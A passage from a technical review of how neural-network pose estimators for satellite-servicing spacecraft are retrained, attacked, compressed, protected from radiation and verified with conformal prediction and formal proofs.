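M is the number of training images, and F measures how strongly the network's answers on them respond to each combination of weights. I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how uncertain the weights were before training. A strong response makes the corresponding part of Σ small. For a new image x, the uncertainty is approximately

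U(x) = Tr(F_x Σ)

F_x measures the same response for the new image, and Tr sums the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The score is high when the network's output for the new image depends on weights that the training images constrained only weakly.

Picking the images with the highest scores can waste labels, since the ten most unfamiliar images may all show the Earth in the background. The full rule therefore also compares images with each other. If the network's outputs on two images depend on the same weights, labelling both adds little. The rule searches for a small set of images that together would be nearly as useful for training as the whole batch.

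Banerjee and colleagues rated each rule on a scale from 0%, the result without retraining, to 100%, the result of labelling every image. Their rule came close to 100% with half the labels. Choosing the images with the highest scores did less well for the same number of labels, and choosing at random did even worse, though it still improved the network. With the limit set at 75% of the images, the full rule never selected more than 60% for labelling.

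Retraining used 1,000 of the 2,000 test images, more than three times the size of the original training set, so the extra data might have helped regardless of what it showed. But in a separate test, retraining reduced the error on sequences with the Earth or lens flare and left it roughly constant on sequences with only empty space in the background, so the network does seem to have adapted to the new conditions.

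The main result is relative, though, so it doesn't show the retrained network's error in degrees or metres, or whether the network would have been safe to use. The benchmark also supplied perfect labels immediately. In orbit, a person or a backup system would have to produce the labels, so this kind of retraining could be done between inspection orbits but not in the last minutes of an approach.

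### Training during the approach

Labels could also come from the servicer's own navigation filter. Park and D'Amico (2023) tested this in *Online Supervised Training of Spaceborne Vision during Proximity Operations*. For each image, the network locates the keypoints and the filter uses them to update its pose estimate. The software then uses that estimate to project the target's known 3D keypoints into the image, and uses the resulting pixel locations as labels. The network takes one small training step towards them.

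The filter's pose can be more accurate than the network's because the filter uses many images and the laws of motion. This pose also provides a label for every keypoint, including those the network misplaced. The researchers trained on only every tenth image to avoid repeating nearly the same view. A training step took 242 milliseconds on a small embedded computer, compared with 24 for an ordinary estimate.

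The researchers tested the method on laboratory images of two simulated flights from the SHIRT dataset. Each flight lasts two orbits, a little over three hours, and has 2,371 images. In one, the servicer keeps a constant distance from a target that turns about one axis. In the other, the servicer spirals inward while the target turns about two axes. The researchers also stopped the ground training early to see how the method worked with weaker networks.

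Online training reduced the filter's errors on both flights if the network had completed more than about 8 of its planned 30 rounds of ground training. The improvement was greater on the constant-distance flight. To check whether the network had only memorised these flights, the researchers also tested it on SPEED+ lightbox photographs. Its accuracy on them stayed about the same after training on the constant-distance flight, and its orientation error fell after training on the spiral, which had shown the target from more directions.

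The method still left a sizeable error in range, which is the hardest quantity for the filter to observe when the distance hardly changes. A biased filter produces biased labels, and a network trained on them may pass the bias back to the filter. Park and D'Amico leave the long-term effect of such biases to future work, because two orbits are too short a time to study it.

A flip would be a more serious problem. The method assumes that the filter has settled on the correct pose before online training begins. If it has settled on a mirrored pose, every training step would train the network to output the mirrored pose. The network and the filter would then agree more closely, which would remove one of the few signs of the error.

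### Why a network that changes in orbit needs new verification

Training on every tenth image of one SHIRT flight updates the weights about 237 times, so the servicer ends the flight using a network that nobody has tested.

The servicer could carry a set of test images and run the network on them after each round of training. At 24 milliseconds per image, processing all 9,531 SPEED+ photographs would take about four minutes. This would show whether the network had become less accurate on laboratory images, but not whether it had learned to process flight images correctly, because the only labels for those come from the filter.

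Banerjee and colleagues note that trusted systems often need updates in separate, numbered versions so that engineers can test each one. A servicer could follow this practice by training a copy of the network while a fixed version steers. Ground teams could compare the two at a holding point and decide whether to switch. They would lose some of the speed that makes online training attractive, but they would know which network was in control.

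### Deliberate interference

An attacker could try to make a servicer fail by misleading its network. Small, calculated changes to an image can cause large errors in a neural network, even when a person would not notice them. Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Machine Learning in Space Systems*, compared three ways of producing such images for a pose network and considered possible defences. They concluded that the network was still vulnerable.

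Wang, Aouf and colleagues at City, University of London and ESA tried to detect the altered images instead. *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation* (2025) uses a direct pose network and rendered approaches to the satellite Jason-1 from 60 m to 10 m. The detector calculates how much each of the pose network's internal features contributed to its answer, and a second network uses these contributions to classify the image as altered or unaltered.

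The detector was least accurate when the alteration was weakest. On rendered approaches, it classified about 97.7% of images correctly at the weakest setting and more than 99.9% at all the others. On laboratory photographs of a mock-up, it classified every image correctly at the three strongest settings, 98.4% at the second weakest and 90.4% at the weakest. The overall averages in the paper, 99.21% and 96.29%, are slightly lower than the averages of the individual results it lists, about 99.5% and 97.8%.

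These percentages combine missed alterations and false alarms. On the laboratory photographs, most of the errors were probably misses, because the detector raised no false alarms on the unaltered images in the tests at stronger settings.

Failing to detect the weakest alterations may not matter if they do no harm. Wang and colleagues tested whether they do, using rendered images and simple guidance software that steered by the latest estimate. At each strength, they tried 24 combinations of starting distance and duration. The weakest alterations never caused the camera to miss its target position, and the strongest tested caused 13 misses. But the second-weakest caused 10 misses and the next strength up only 2, so one run per combination is probably too few for firm conclusions. Weak alterations also affected the position estimate more on the laboratory photographs than on rendered images.

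The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same type of alteration, so its accuracy on other types is unknown. A summary of the same project, ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), reports that accuracy fell to 80% when the interference was applied physically in the laboratory rather than to the image file. At 80% accuracy, the detector would misclassify about 360 of the 1,800 images in an hour-long approach. Changes in lighting and the camera's processing may explain the drop.

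ESA notes that the project did not thoroughly examine what the spacecraft should do after an alarm. The detector is itself a neural network, which goes against the ECSS handbook's advice not to protect machine learning with more machine learning. None of these studies shows how often ordinary noise or glare would cause a similar error, because they used alterations designed to mislead the network.

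### Compressing the network

One way to shrink a network for the flight computer is to store each weight with fewer bits. Price and colleagues tried this on a direct pose network with about 11 million weights, trained on rendered images of a tumbling Japanese rocket stage. They converted some weights to values from a short list, retrained the rest to compensate, and repeated this until they had converted them all.

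| Bits per weight | Theoretical size | Error in the image plane | Error out of the image plane | Overall test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 44 MB | 1.89° | 0.88° | 435 |
| 4 | 5.5 MB | 1.83° | 0.93° | 567 |
| 2 | 2.75 MB | 3.04° | 1.99° | 1,048 |

The 4-bit network is almost as accurate as the original on the two angles, but its test loss, which also covers the other outputs, rose by 30%. Some of those outputs must have become less accurate, so a team that checks only its main error measures could miss part of the damage.

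The tests also used only rendered images, on which a smaller network may lose little accuracy even if it does much worse on photographs. Park and D'Amico compared two sizes of the SPNv2 network, though they reduced the number of weights rather than the bits per weight. Going from 10.6 million weights to 4.1 million raised the orientation error from 0.56 to 0.71 degrees on rendered images and from 5.59 to 10.58 degrees on sunlamp photographs. Storing weights with fewer bits may not have the same effect, but a team should test its compressed network on photographs before assuming that it is as reliable as the original.

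### Radiation and bit flips

A charged particle that strikes a memory chip can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The effect on a network depends on which bit flips. Computers usually store a weight as a number multiplied by a power of two, and a flip in the power can change the weight enormously. In an example from *Machine Learning in Space*, one such flip turns 12.4 into about 53 billion. A flip in one of the number's last bits would hardly change the weight.

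The measurements below come from other kinds of network, so they only roughly indicate how bit flips would affect a pose network. *Machine Learning in Space* reports 19,800 simulated flips in three networks that mark regions of an image. Most single flips had a negligible effect. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) found that the early layers of a network, which process the image first, are more sensitive than later ones. A random sample of flips could therefore show a small average effect and still miss the few flips that cause serious errors.

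Engineers can also measure how often bits flip by placing a chip in a particle beam. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), the memory holding a small network had 492 flips after 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons had passed through each square centimetre. Dividing the flips by the neutrons per square centimetre gives the memory's cross-section, about 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ cm², which measures how easily particles upset it. Multiplying the cross-section by the number of particles that pass through each square centimetre per second gives the expected flip rate. In the beam, this was one flip every 46 seconds, but the network used only 3.9% of the memory, so a flip occurred in that part about every 20 minutes. The rate in orbit would differ because the beam is far more intense and orbit has a different mix of particles.

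How long the damage lasts matters as much as its size. A bit flip in a temporary value during a calculation spoils one pose estimate, which a filter may reject. A flip in a stored weight affects every later image until the weight is restored, so it could cause a consistent error, which is the hardest kind for a filter to catch.

*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) proposes simulating faults during training to make the network more tolerant of them. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) extends this approach with a method that reconstructs damaged weights from undamaged ones. If designers accept a 5% increase in error, the method lets the computer wait a median of 2.04 times as long between memory clean-ups, while a standard error-correcting code lets it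 wait 1.62 times as long. If they accept a 50% increase, the factors are 1.96 for the method and 1.07 for the code.

If the weights are meant to stay fixed, conventional software can protect them more simply. It can calculate a checksum of the stored weights at regular intervals, compare it with the original, and reload the network from protected memory if the two differ. Online training changes the weights deliberately, so the software has to save a new reference copy and checksum after every update.

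### Seeing which parts of the target a network uses

Tests like these measure how far a network's estimates change but don't show why. If engineers knew which features of the target a network relies on, they could judge which changes are likely to cause errors. Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, developed a way to make those features visible.

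One method takes a trained pose network, leaves it unchanged, and trains a neural radiance field to render images from which the network recovers the correct pose. The radiance field is not trained to make the images look like the satellite, so it tends to render sparse images that show only the features the pose network needs. Training the radiance field takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

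For a version of SPNv2 trained to locate keypoints and estimate the pose directly, the pictures mostly show the edges of Tango's body and its antennas, along with small asymmetrical parts such as sun sensors. These features are sensible because edges look similar under different lighting and asymmetrical parts help distinguish a pose from its mirror image.

The researchers also trained a version to estimate the pose directly, without learning keypoints. Its pictures lacked the thin side antennas and contained traces of the solar panels' texture, which suggests that it had learned details specific to the rendered images. Its larger error on sunlamp photographs, 34.9 degrees compared with 15.5 degrees for the version that learned both tasks, supports this reading.

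Such a picture could help a team choose its tests. If the network relies heavily on one antenna, the team should test it on images in which that antenna is bent or missing. If it relies on surface texture, the team should vary the texture or retrain the network. A reviewer could also use the picture to question a good test score that depends on a feature likely to change in orbit.

The picture shows a set of features that is enough for the network to find the pose, but it may leave out others that could influence the estimate. Legrand and colleagues set every pixel outside the target to black, so the method cannot show whether the Earth in the background would mislead the network. They tested one network design on one satellite and give no rule for deciding when a picture is good enough. The method can point to a weakness, but a picture with sensible features doesn't provide a failure rate.

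### Event cameras

Engineers can address harsh light by changing the sensor instead of making the network more tolerant. An event camera records brightness changes at each pixel as they happen, rather than complete pictures. This reduces motion blur and lets the camera cope with very bright and very dark areas at the same time. However, developers still have to train the network mostly on simulated data, which does not fully reproduce the noise and stray background signals of real event cameras.

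*Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery for Event-based Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Janga, Kota and Chakravarthi, 2026) reports results for two systems that learned poses from simulated recordings of the satellite PROBA-2. The challenge organisers tested both on real recordings of a mock-up. The keypoint system had a mean orientation error of 1.18 radians (about 67 degrees) and a position error of 2.9% of the range, or about 29 cm at 10 m. The direct-regression system had a mean orientation error of 0.91 radians (about 52 degrees) and a position error of 13.4% of the range, or about 1.3 m at 10 m.

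Both orientation errors are far above the 30-degree threshold for a flip. The best system achieves errors of 1 to 2 degrees on SPEED+ photographs, but the targets and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison. These entries were not the strongest in the challenge, so their errors don't show the limit of what event cameras can do.

Both systems also benefited from knowledge of the test conditions. The keypoint system adapted using unlabelled real recordings, and the direct system used simulated disturbances chosen to match the laboratory. Without adaptation, the keypoint system's orientation error was about 110 degrees, not much better than guessing.

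Earlier results on the same recordings can look better than they were because some systems discarded estimates with low confidence. One published keypoint system gave a pose for only 17% of the real frames, and a direct system for 73%. Janga and colleagues scored their systems on every frame. They recommend that future studies separately report position error, orientation error and the share of frames with an answer, since a servicer's operators need to know how often it will have no pose.

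## Statistical guarantees and mathematical proofs

Laboratory tests measure how often a network is wrong over thousands of images. During an approach, the servicer's software has one new image and one pose estimate, and it needs a measure of how far off that estimate could be. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the single pose with a set of poses designed to contain the true pose at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Formal verification is stricter because it tries to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range.

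### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction works with any trained network without changing it. The team needs a calibration set of labelled images that it did not use for training. For each image, the team calculates a score that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct answer. For a network that estimated only range, the score could be the error in metres.

The team then chooses the miss rate α that it will accept and sorts the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold τ is the score at position

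⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the software returns every answer whose score would be no larger than τ. If τ is 0.3 m and the network estimates a range of 10 m, the software returns all ranges from 9.7 to 10.3 m.

With 999 calibration images and α = 0.1, τ is the 900th smallest calibration score, because 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Nobody can calculate that score without the correct answer, but it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 900 and therefore no larger than τ. In those cases, the returned set contains the correct answer.

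Researchers call the share of images whose set contains the correct answer the coverage. Chenni and colleagues give the general guarantee as

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The guarantee holds for bad networks as well as good ones. A bad network has larger scores, so τ is larger and the sets are wider.

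The ranking argument works only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent images from the same source are exchangeable. If the new images come from a harder source, their scores tend to rank higher, and fewer than 90% of them fall below τ. Yang and Pavone (2023) note in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* that the assumption typically fails if the calibration set is a single video, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

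### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a team could have drawn. The team has only one set, and its actual coverage depends on which images are in it. By Yang and Pavone's formula for this variation, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92% with 999 calibration images, and roughly between 86% and 94% with 200.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over images, so, like average accuracy, it can hide poor results in bad light. A method could cover 45% of the darkest tenth of images and 95% of the rest, and still reach 90% overall.

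A 10% miss rate is also high for a spacecraft that must avoid a collision. In an hour-long approach with 1,800 images, about 180 sets would not contain the true pose. The team can choose a smaller α, but the formula for τ works only if n is at least 1/α − 1. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 calibration images, and with exactly 999, τ is the largest calibration score. The 11,994 rendered validation images in SPEED+ could allow a miss rate as low as about 1 in 12,000. At rates that low, the network's few worst failures determine τ, so the sets are likely to be very large.

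### From keypoints to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone, working at NVIDIA, applied conformal prediction to the keypoint pipeline. They first scale each heatmap so that its values add up to 1. The heatmap for keypoint k then has its peak at pixel q_k, with a peak probability p_k. If the true location of the keypoint is y_k, the score of the whole image is

s = max_k p_k‖y_k − q_k‖

The score is a maximum over the keypoints, so the worst keypoint determines it. Multiplying by the peak probability p_k makes confident mistakes count for more. For example, a 10-pixel error scores 3 if p_k is 0.3, but 0.5 if p_k is 0.05.

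After calibration, the software can draw a disk around each detected keypoint q_k. A location y passes the threshold if p_k‖y − q_k‖ ≤ τ, where p_k is the keypoint's peak probability, so the disk has radius τ/p_k. If τ is 1.2, a peak probability of 0.3 gives a radius of 4 pixels, and 0.05 gives a radius of 24 pixels.

Because the score uses the worst keypoint, the 90% guarantee applies to all the keypoints together. If a team calibrated each of Tango's 11 keypoints separately at 90% and the keypoints' errors were independent, all 11 would lie inside their disks on only about 31% of images (0.9¹¹).

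The last step is to find the poses that fit. The pose set contains every pose that places all the keypoints inside their disks:

S = {(R, t) : ‖π(RY_k + t) − q_k‖ ≤ τ/p_k for every k}

The true pose is in S exactly when all the true keypoints are in their disks, so the 90% guarantee for the keypoints also applies to the pose. This holds regardless of how well the PnP solver works, as long as the 3D positions Y_k are correct. If an antenna has bent, the set may exclude the true pose even if the network located the antenna's tip perfectly.

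A servicer still needs a single pose to steer by. Yang and Pavone choose three keypoints at random, pick a random point in each keypoint's disk, and solve for the pose. They keep the pose if it also places every other keypoint inside its disk. A thousand tries typically give about 100 valid poses, which they average. The whole procedure takes less than a second.

They also calculate how wrong the average pose could be by searching S for the pose farthest from it. With 90% probability, the real error is no larger than this distance. The calculation took about eight seconds on a workstation, compared with the two seconds per image that Park and D'Amico use as their reference. A faster version took 0.1 seconds, but at a 90% target its limit on the orientation error was always at least 100 degrees.

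Yang and Pavone tested the method on photographs of eight small objects on a cluttered table, using 200 images for calibration. Coverage was generally within five percentage points of the target, and mostly above it. The 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images, which brings the measured coverage slightly closer to the target.

For one object, an egg box, the limit on the orientation error was mostly 180 degrees, which rules out nothing. The box is nearly symmetric, and the people who labelled the images had apparently not agreed on which way round it was. This made many calibration scores very large, so the disks were about ten times larger than for the other objects. Yang and Pavone see an advantage in this because it alerts the user to the problem. A network that flipped on more than 10% of its calibration images would also enlarge the disks at a 90% target, since a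 flip puts keypoints far from their true locations.

### Empty sets and silent failures

Sometimes no pose fits all the disks, and the set is empty. An empty set cannot contain the true pose, so if the guarantee holds, this happens on at most a fraction α of images. The software can treat an empty set as an alarm and reject the estimate.

The alarm does not go off if the set contains some poses but not the true one. A flip is likely to cause this silent failure, because the disks fit the mirrored pose well. The alarm is better at catching scattered errors, such as three keypoints lost in glare.

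### Satellite versions tested on rendered images

A group at China's National University of Defense Technology adapted the method to satellites in 2025. According to Chenni and colleagues, the group replaced the heatmaps with a network that outputs each keypoint's coordinates and an uncertainty, and calibrated each keypoint separately.

*Deterministic Object Pose Confidence Region Estimation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a second method from the same group. They trained it on 10,000 rendered images from the older SPEED dataset, calibrated it on another 1,000 and tested it on a further 1,000, and repeated this with six different splits. At a 90% target, all the keypoints were inside their disks on 89.7% of test images.

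The second method calculates how much a small shift in each keypoint would change the pose, and uses this to draw an ellipsoid around the estimate, instead of checking which poses fit the disks. The average position ellipsoid has the same volume as a sphere with a radius of about 5.5 cm. On the same images, Yang and Pavone's sampling method mostly gave position sets larger than a cubic metre.

However, the ellipsoids contained the true position on only 86.7% of images and the true orientation on 88.8%. The relationship between pixels and poses is nonlinear, so converting from one to the other loses some coverage. Wang and colleagues call the assumption of linearity a key limitation because it undermines the guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) also turns conformal bounds on keypoints into an ellipsoid of poses, but for everyday objects rather than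 satellites.

Both satellite methods used rendered images for calibration and testing, so the two sets were exchangeable by design. A mission would calibrate on rendered images but apply the result to real ones.

### Rendered calibration on laboratory photographs

To measure what happens in that case, Chenni and colleagues trained a heatmap network on the rendered SPEED+ images, calibrated it on other rendered images using Yang and Pavone's method, and tested it on all the lightbox and sunlamp photographs. They then repeated the test after using CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make the calibration images look like the photographs. The table gives the results for both calibrations as percentages of the test photographs.

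| Target | Calibration images | Lightbox: covered / empty / silent failure | Sunlamp: covered / empty / silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rendered | 80.4 / 11.6 / 8.0 | 66.0 / 15.9 / 18.1 |
| 90% | Translated | 93.6 / 3.5 / 2.9 | 92.9 / 4.2 / 2.9 |
| 80% | Rendered | 31.2 / 27.5 / 41.3 | 10.6 / 48.5 / 40.9 |
| 80% | Translated | 92.8 / 5.0 / 2.2 | 91.3 / 6.1 / 2.6 |
| 70% | Rendered | 10.4 / 46.1 / 43.5 | 1.5 / 72.4 / 26.0 |
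| 70% | Translated | 92.1 / 6.5 / 1.3 | 87.9 / 9.0 / 3.1 |

With calibration on rendered images, coverage was below the target in all six cases. At a 90% target, almost one in five sunlamp images had a plausible set of poses that excluded the true one. At a 70% target, such silent failures reached 43.5% on lightbox images. They were less common on sunlamp images at that target, but only because the disks were so small that most sets were empty.

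The network's errors are larger on photographs, but its confidence doesn't fall enough to compensate, so the threshold from the rendered images is too small. In Chenni and colleagues' example photographs, the typical disk had a radius of about 11 pixels at a 90% target and less than 4 pixels at a 70% target.

The table also suggests that counting empty sets could reveal the problem without any labels. If the guarantee held, at most 10% of the sets could be empty at a 90% target, 20% at an 80% target, and 30% at a 70% target. With rendered calibration, the share of empty sets exceeded these limits every time. A servicer could count empty sets in flight, but at a 90% target it would need well over a thousand independent images to distinguish lightbox's 11.6% from the permitted 10%. A low count would not prove that the guarantee held, because silent failures don't produce empty sets.

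### Calibrating on translated images

The repair is meant to change only the appearance of rendered images. Their labels then stay correct, because a pose label depends on where the satellite's parts appear in the image, not on their colour or brightness. CycleGAN learns to make this change from a set of rendered images and a set of unlabelled photographs. During training it must also convert each altered image back to the original, which makes it less likely to move or remove parts of the satellite.

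Chenni and colleagues trained one translator for lightbox and another for sunlamp. They left the pose network unchanged and recalculated only τ. Coverage rose above all three targets (90%, 80% and 70%) on both sets of photographs. A second translation network, DUNIT, which handles the satellite separately from the background, gave coverage within half a percentage point of CycleGAN's. Silent failures never exceeded 3.3% with either translation network at any of the three targets.

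The drawback is much larger pose sets. In the example photographs, the typical disk radius at a 90% target grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. For the camera described earlier, 100 pixels at a range of 10 m correspond to 33 cm. The average pose also became less accurate, because the software samples it from these larger disks. Its median orientation error was between 2.3 and 2.6 degrees.

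Lowering the coverage target shrinks the sets. At a 70% target, the average pose was about as accurate as with rendered calibration. Its pose score was 0.082 on lightbox, compared with 0.081 for rendered calibration, and 0.100 on sunlamp, compared with 0.103. Coverage was still about 92% on lightbox and 88% on sunlamp. Chenni and colleagues therefore recommend a moderate target.

That advice is hard to apply before a mission. A team that sets the target at 70% is guaranteed at most 70%, and can find out that the actual figure is 92% only by testing on labelled photographs. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the result exceeds the target because most photographs score well below every threshold they tried, while the network fails so badly on a few that no threshold includes them. That second group could be a quite different size in orbit.

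### The opposite result at a 95% target

The order reverses at a 95% target. Calibrating on rendered images gave coverage of 96.6% on lightbox and 96.8% on sunlamp, both above the target. Calibrating on CycleGAN's translated images gave 94.5% and 93.7%, just below it.

The network and the photographs were the same in both tests, so the higher coverage can only come from a larger τ and does not show that rendered calibration is safe at high targets. The rendered threshold at a 95% target must even be larger than the translated one at 90%, because it gave higher coverage. On the example photographs, the rendered disks would therefore have typical radii of more than 86 pixels at a 95% target, compared with 11 at 90%.

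The likely reason is that the network does very well on most rendered images and very badly on a few. At a 90% target, the threshold falls among the good results. At 95%, it falls among the failures, and the disks become so large that they contain the true keypoints on photographs too. This depends on how many rendered images the network fails on. A better network might fail on only 2% of them, and calibrating on rendered images could then fall short at a 95% target too.

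### Why the repair is not a guarantee

If the translated images had exactly the same distribution of scores as the real ones, the original guarantee would apply again. Otherwise, Chenni and colleagues use a known result that limits the damage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q)

P is the distribution of scores on the translated images and Q is the distribution on the real ones. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%.

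Calibrating on rendered images with a 70% coverage target covered only 1.5% of sunlamp photographs. By the same formula, the distance between the distributions of rendered images and sunlamp photographs must be at least about 0.68.

The formula compares scores rather than images, so a translated image can look wrong to a person and still be useful for calibration if the network makes the same size of error on it as on a real image. But calculating the real scores requires the true poses, so a team cannot measure the distance without labelled real images. If it had enough of those, it could calibrate on them instead of the translated ones. Chenni and colleagues accept that their coverage is an empirical result for SPEED+ and not a guarantee for other targets or lighting.

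The test conditions were also favourable, because the translators had learned from the same photographs, without the labels, that Chenni and colleagues later used for testing. A servicer could collect such photographs only after arriving, for example while circling the target. It could then send them to the ground and receive a new value of τ before the final approach. Only τ would change, so the team would not have to verify a new network. But these photographs would show the target from farther away and perhaps in different light, so the new threshold might not suit the last few metres.

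### Proving a property for every input

Conformal prediction is designed to control the number of failures, while formal verification is designed to rule them out for a defined set of inputs. For formal verification, engineers define a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. They then use a verification tool to try to prove that the network's output is in Y for every input in X, including untested ones.

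A common approach is to work out the range of possible values layer by layer. Suppose one unit of the network calculates max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The tool passes this range to the next layer and repeats the process through the last layer. If the final range is inside Y, the proof is complete.

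The calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. Suppose two units always output the same value, which lies in a range 0.2 wide, and a third unit subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always zero, but a tool that tracks only the ranges will calculate a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can grow until the tool can't prove a true property. More exact methods need much more computation, which is one reason the ECSS handbook is cautious about proofs.

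### Why a limit on each pixel does not describe lighting

The set of images X has to cover the changes the network will meet. The usual choice is every image whose pixels each differ from those of a starting image by at most a small amount ε. This set describes sensor noise reasonably well, but Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* that it does not describe a change in lighting, which alters many pixels together and by a large amount.

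Making ε large enough to include strong shadows would make the test impossible for any network to pass. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a shadow darkens part of the satellite by 0.5. To include the shadow, ε must be at least 0.5. A blank grey image with a brightness of 0.5 everywhere is then within ε of every possible image, including images of the satellite's front and images of its back. The network gives only one answer for the grey image, and that answer cannot be right for both.

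Luo and colleagues build X from examples instead. They take a starting image X₀ and several altered versions X₁ to X_n, and include every blend of them:

X = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + w_nX_n

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. If X₁ shows the same scene at half the brightness, the blends cover every brightness in between. The altered versions can also show motion blur or dust on the lens. Moving shadows are harder to describe this way. Blending two images with the shadow in different places produces two faint shadows, but the real image halfway between them has one dark shadow in a new place.

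### A proof method for parked airplanes

Luo and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, applied this idea to a pipeline similar to those used for satellites. A camera photographs a parked airplane from above, a network locates 23 keypoints on the airplane, and PnP calculates the pose.

One method starts from the largest acceptable pose error and works backwards. It uses the sensitivity of PnP to each keypoint to calculate how many pixels that keypoint may move before the pose error becomes too large. It then treats each heatmap as a classification problem in which every pixel is a class, and requires the highest-scoring pixel to stay within the permitted distance. Existing verification tools can handle problems in this form.

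Luo and colleagues replaced one operation near the end of the network with a simpler one to make the calculation manageable. The tools therefore check a modified network, and a proof applies to the original only under certain conditions. The researchers describe their work as the first to certify a keypoint pose pipeline of realistic size. They say the closest earlier work allowed only very slight changes to the image and did not include PnP.

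*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies all the keypoints together, whereas earlier methods checked them one by one. This should help because the pose error depends on how the keypoint errors combine. If every keypoint shifts one pixel to the left, the estimated position moves slightly sideways and the orientation hardly changes. If the keypoints on one side shift up and those on the other side shift down, the satellite appears to have turned. Limits set separately for each keypoint have to allow for the worst combination, so they may reject a network whose errors are harmless.

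Each of these proofs applies to one starting image and the altered versions around it, and nobody has images from the real approach before launch. A team could prove that its network handles 10,000 rendered images and all their blends, but the proof would cover an image from orbit only if that image were one of those blends. The synthetic-to-real gap makes that unlikely.

### Certifiable pose solvers

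Researchers have had more success with proofs about the last step of the pipeline, where the software calculates a pose from the keypoints. Ordinary solvers improve a starting guess until they can't improve it further, so they may stop at a pose that is better than similar poses but not the best overall. RANSAC tries random combinations of keypoints and can miss the best one. Yang and Pavone note that such methods often fail without any sign of it.

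A certifiable solver also calculates a lower limit on the error that any pose could achieve by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some constraints until the problem is easy enough to solve exactly. Suppose the solver finds a pose whose squared pixel errors add up to 12. If the minimum of the relaxed problem is also 12, this proves that no other pose fits the keypoints better. If the relaxed minimum is 9, a better pose may exist.

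Yang and Pavone use the same technique to find the pose in S that is farthest from their average. In 99% of 8,784 test problems, the gap between the two values was less than a thousandth, so the answers were effectively exact.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* lists several related methods. Talak and colleagues (2023) correct misplaced keypoints and certify the resulting pose, but their method uses 3D point clouds, such as those from a lidar, rather than camera images. Holmes and colleagues (2025) built a certifiable solver into a network that locates a robot from camera images in difficult lighting. The solver's certificate is valid only when the relaxed problem has the same minimum as the original.

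A certificate proves that the pose is the best fit to the detected keypoints. As Yang and Pavone point out, the best fit can still be far from the true pose if the keypoints are wrong. A solver could therefore certify a flip. Certifiable solvers can rule out errors by the solver but not errors by the network. PnP produced physically impossible positions in some of Church and Nikolian's tests, and a certifiable solver could rule these out if they came from a poor search.

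### The STARS docking proof

Hobbs and colleagues report a proof that covers a whole spacecraft docking manoeuvre, but the neural network involved decides how to fire the thrusters and does not process images. The work was part of STARS, a US Air Force research programme on autonomous satellites. Working with researchers at Stanford, the STARS team proved that, for docking in two dimensions, a spacecraft starting anywhere in a bounded region around the target would eventually dock and would never arrive faster than a safe speed.

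This is much stronger than a test result, because it covers every starting point in the region and every step that follows. Hobbs and colleagues call the method state of the art but say it shows that current techniques can handle only networks with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion. A network that takes a spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions has four inputs, while one that takes a small greyscale crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176.

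The proof also assumes that the controller has the spacecraft's correct position, so it doesn't cover a navigation error like DART's.

In principle, a team could combine the two kinds of evidence by proving that the controller docks safely whenever the pose error is below some limit, and using conformal prediction to show that the error stays below it. But the controller needs a good estimate at every step. To be 99% sure that all 1,800 pose sets in an hour-long approach contain the true pose, without assuming anything about how the misses are spread, the team would need a miss rate of about 1 in 180,000 per image. That would require about 180,000 labelled calibration images, all exchangeable with images from orbit. For controllers too complex to verify in advance, the STARS team uses run-time assurance, software that checks each command before the spacecraft carries it out.

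## Tests of filters, monitors and fallbacks in the control loop

Other software can make a servicer safer by catching its pose network's errors in time. A navigation filter can reject a pose that the target could not have reached since the last image. A runtime monitor can flag images unlike those the network was trained on, and a fallback manoeuvre can take the servicer out of danger. These safeguards give much less protection if they depend on the network's output, as DART's collision-avoidance function depended on the faulty navigation data.

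### How a Kalman filter checks a pose

A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate of the target's pose and motion, along with a measure of its uncertainty. When a new image arrives, the filter predicts the pose, using orbital mechanics for the position and the last estimated spin for the orientation. It then compares this prediction with the network's output, and either rejects the output or moves its estimate part of the way towards that output.

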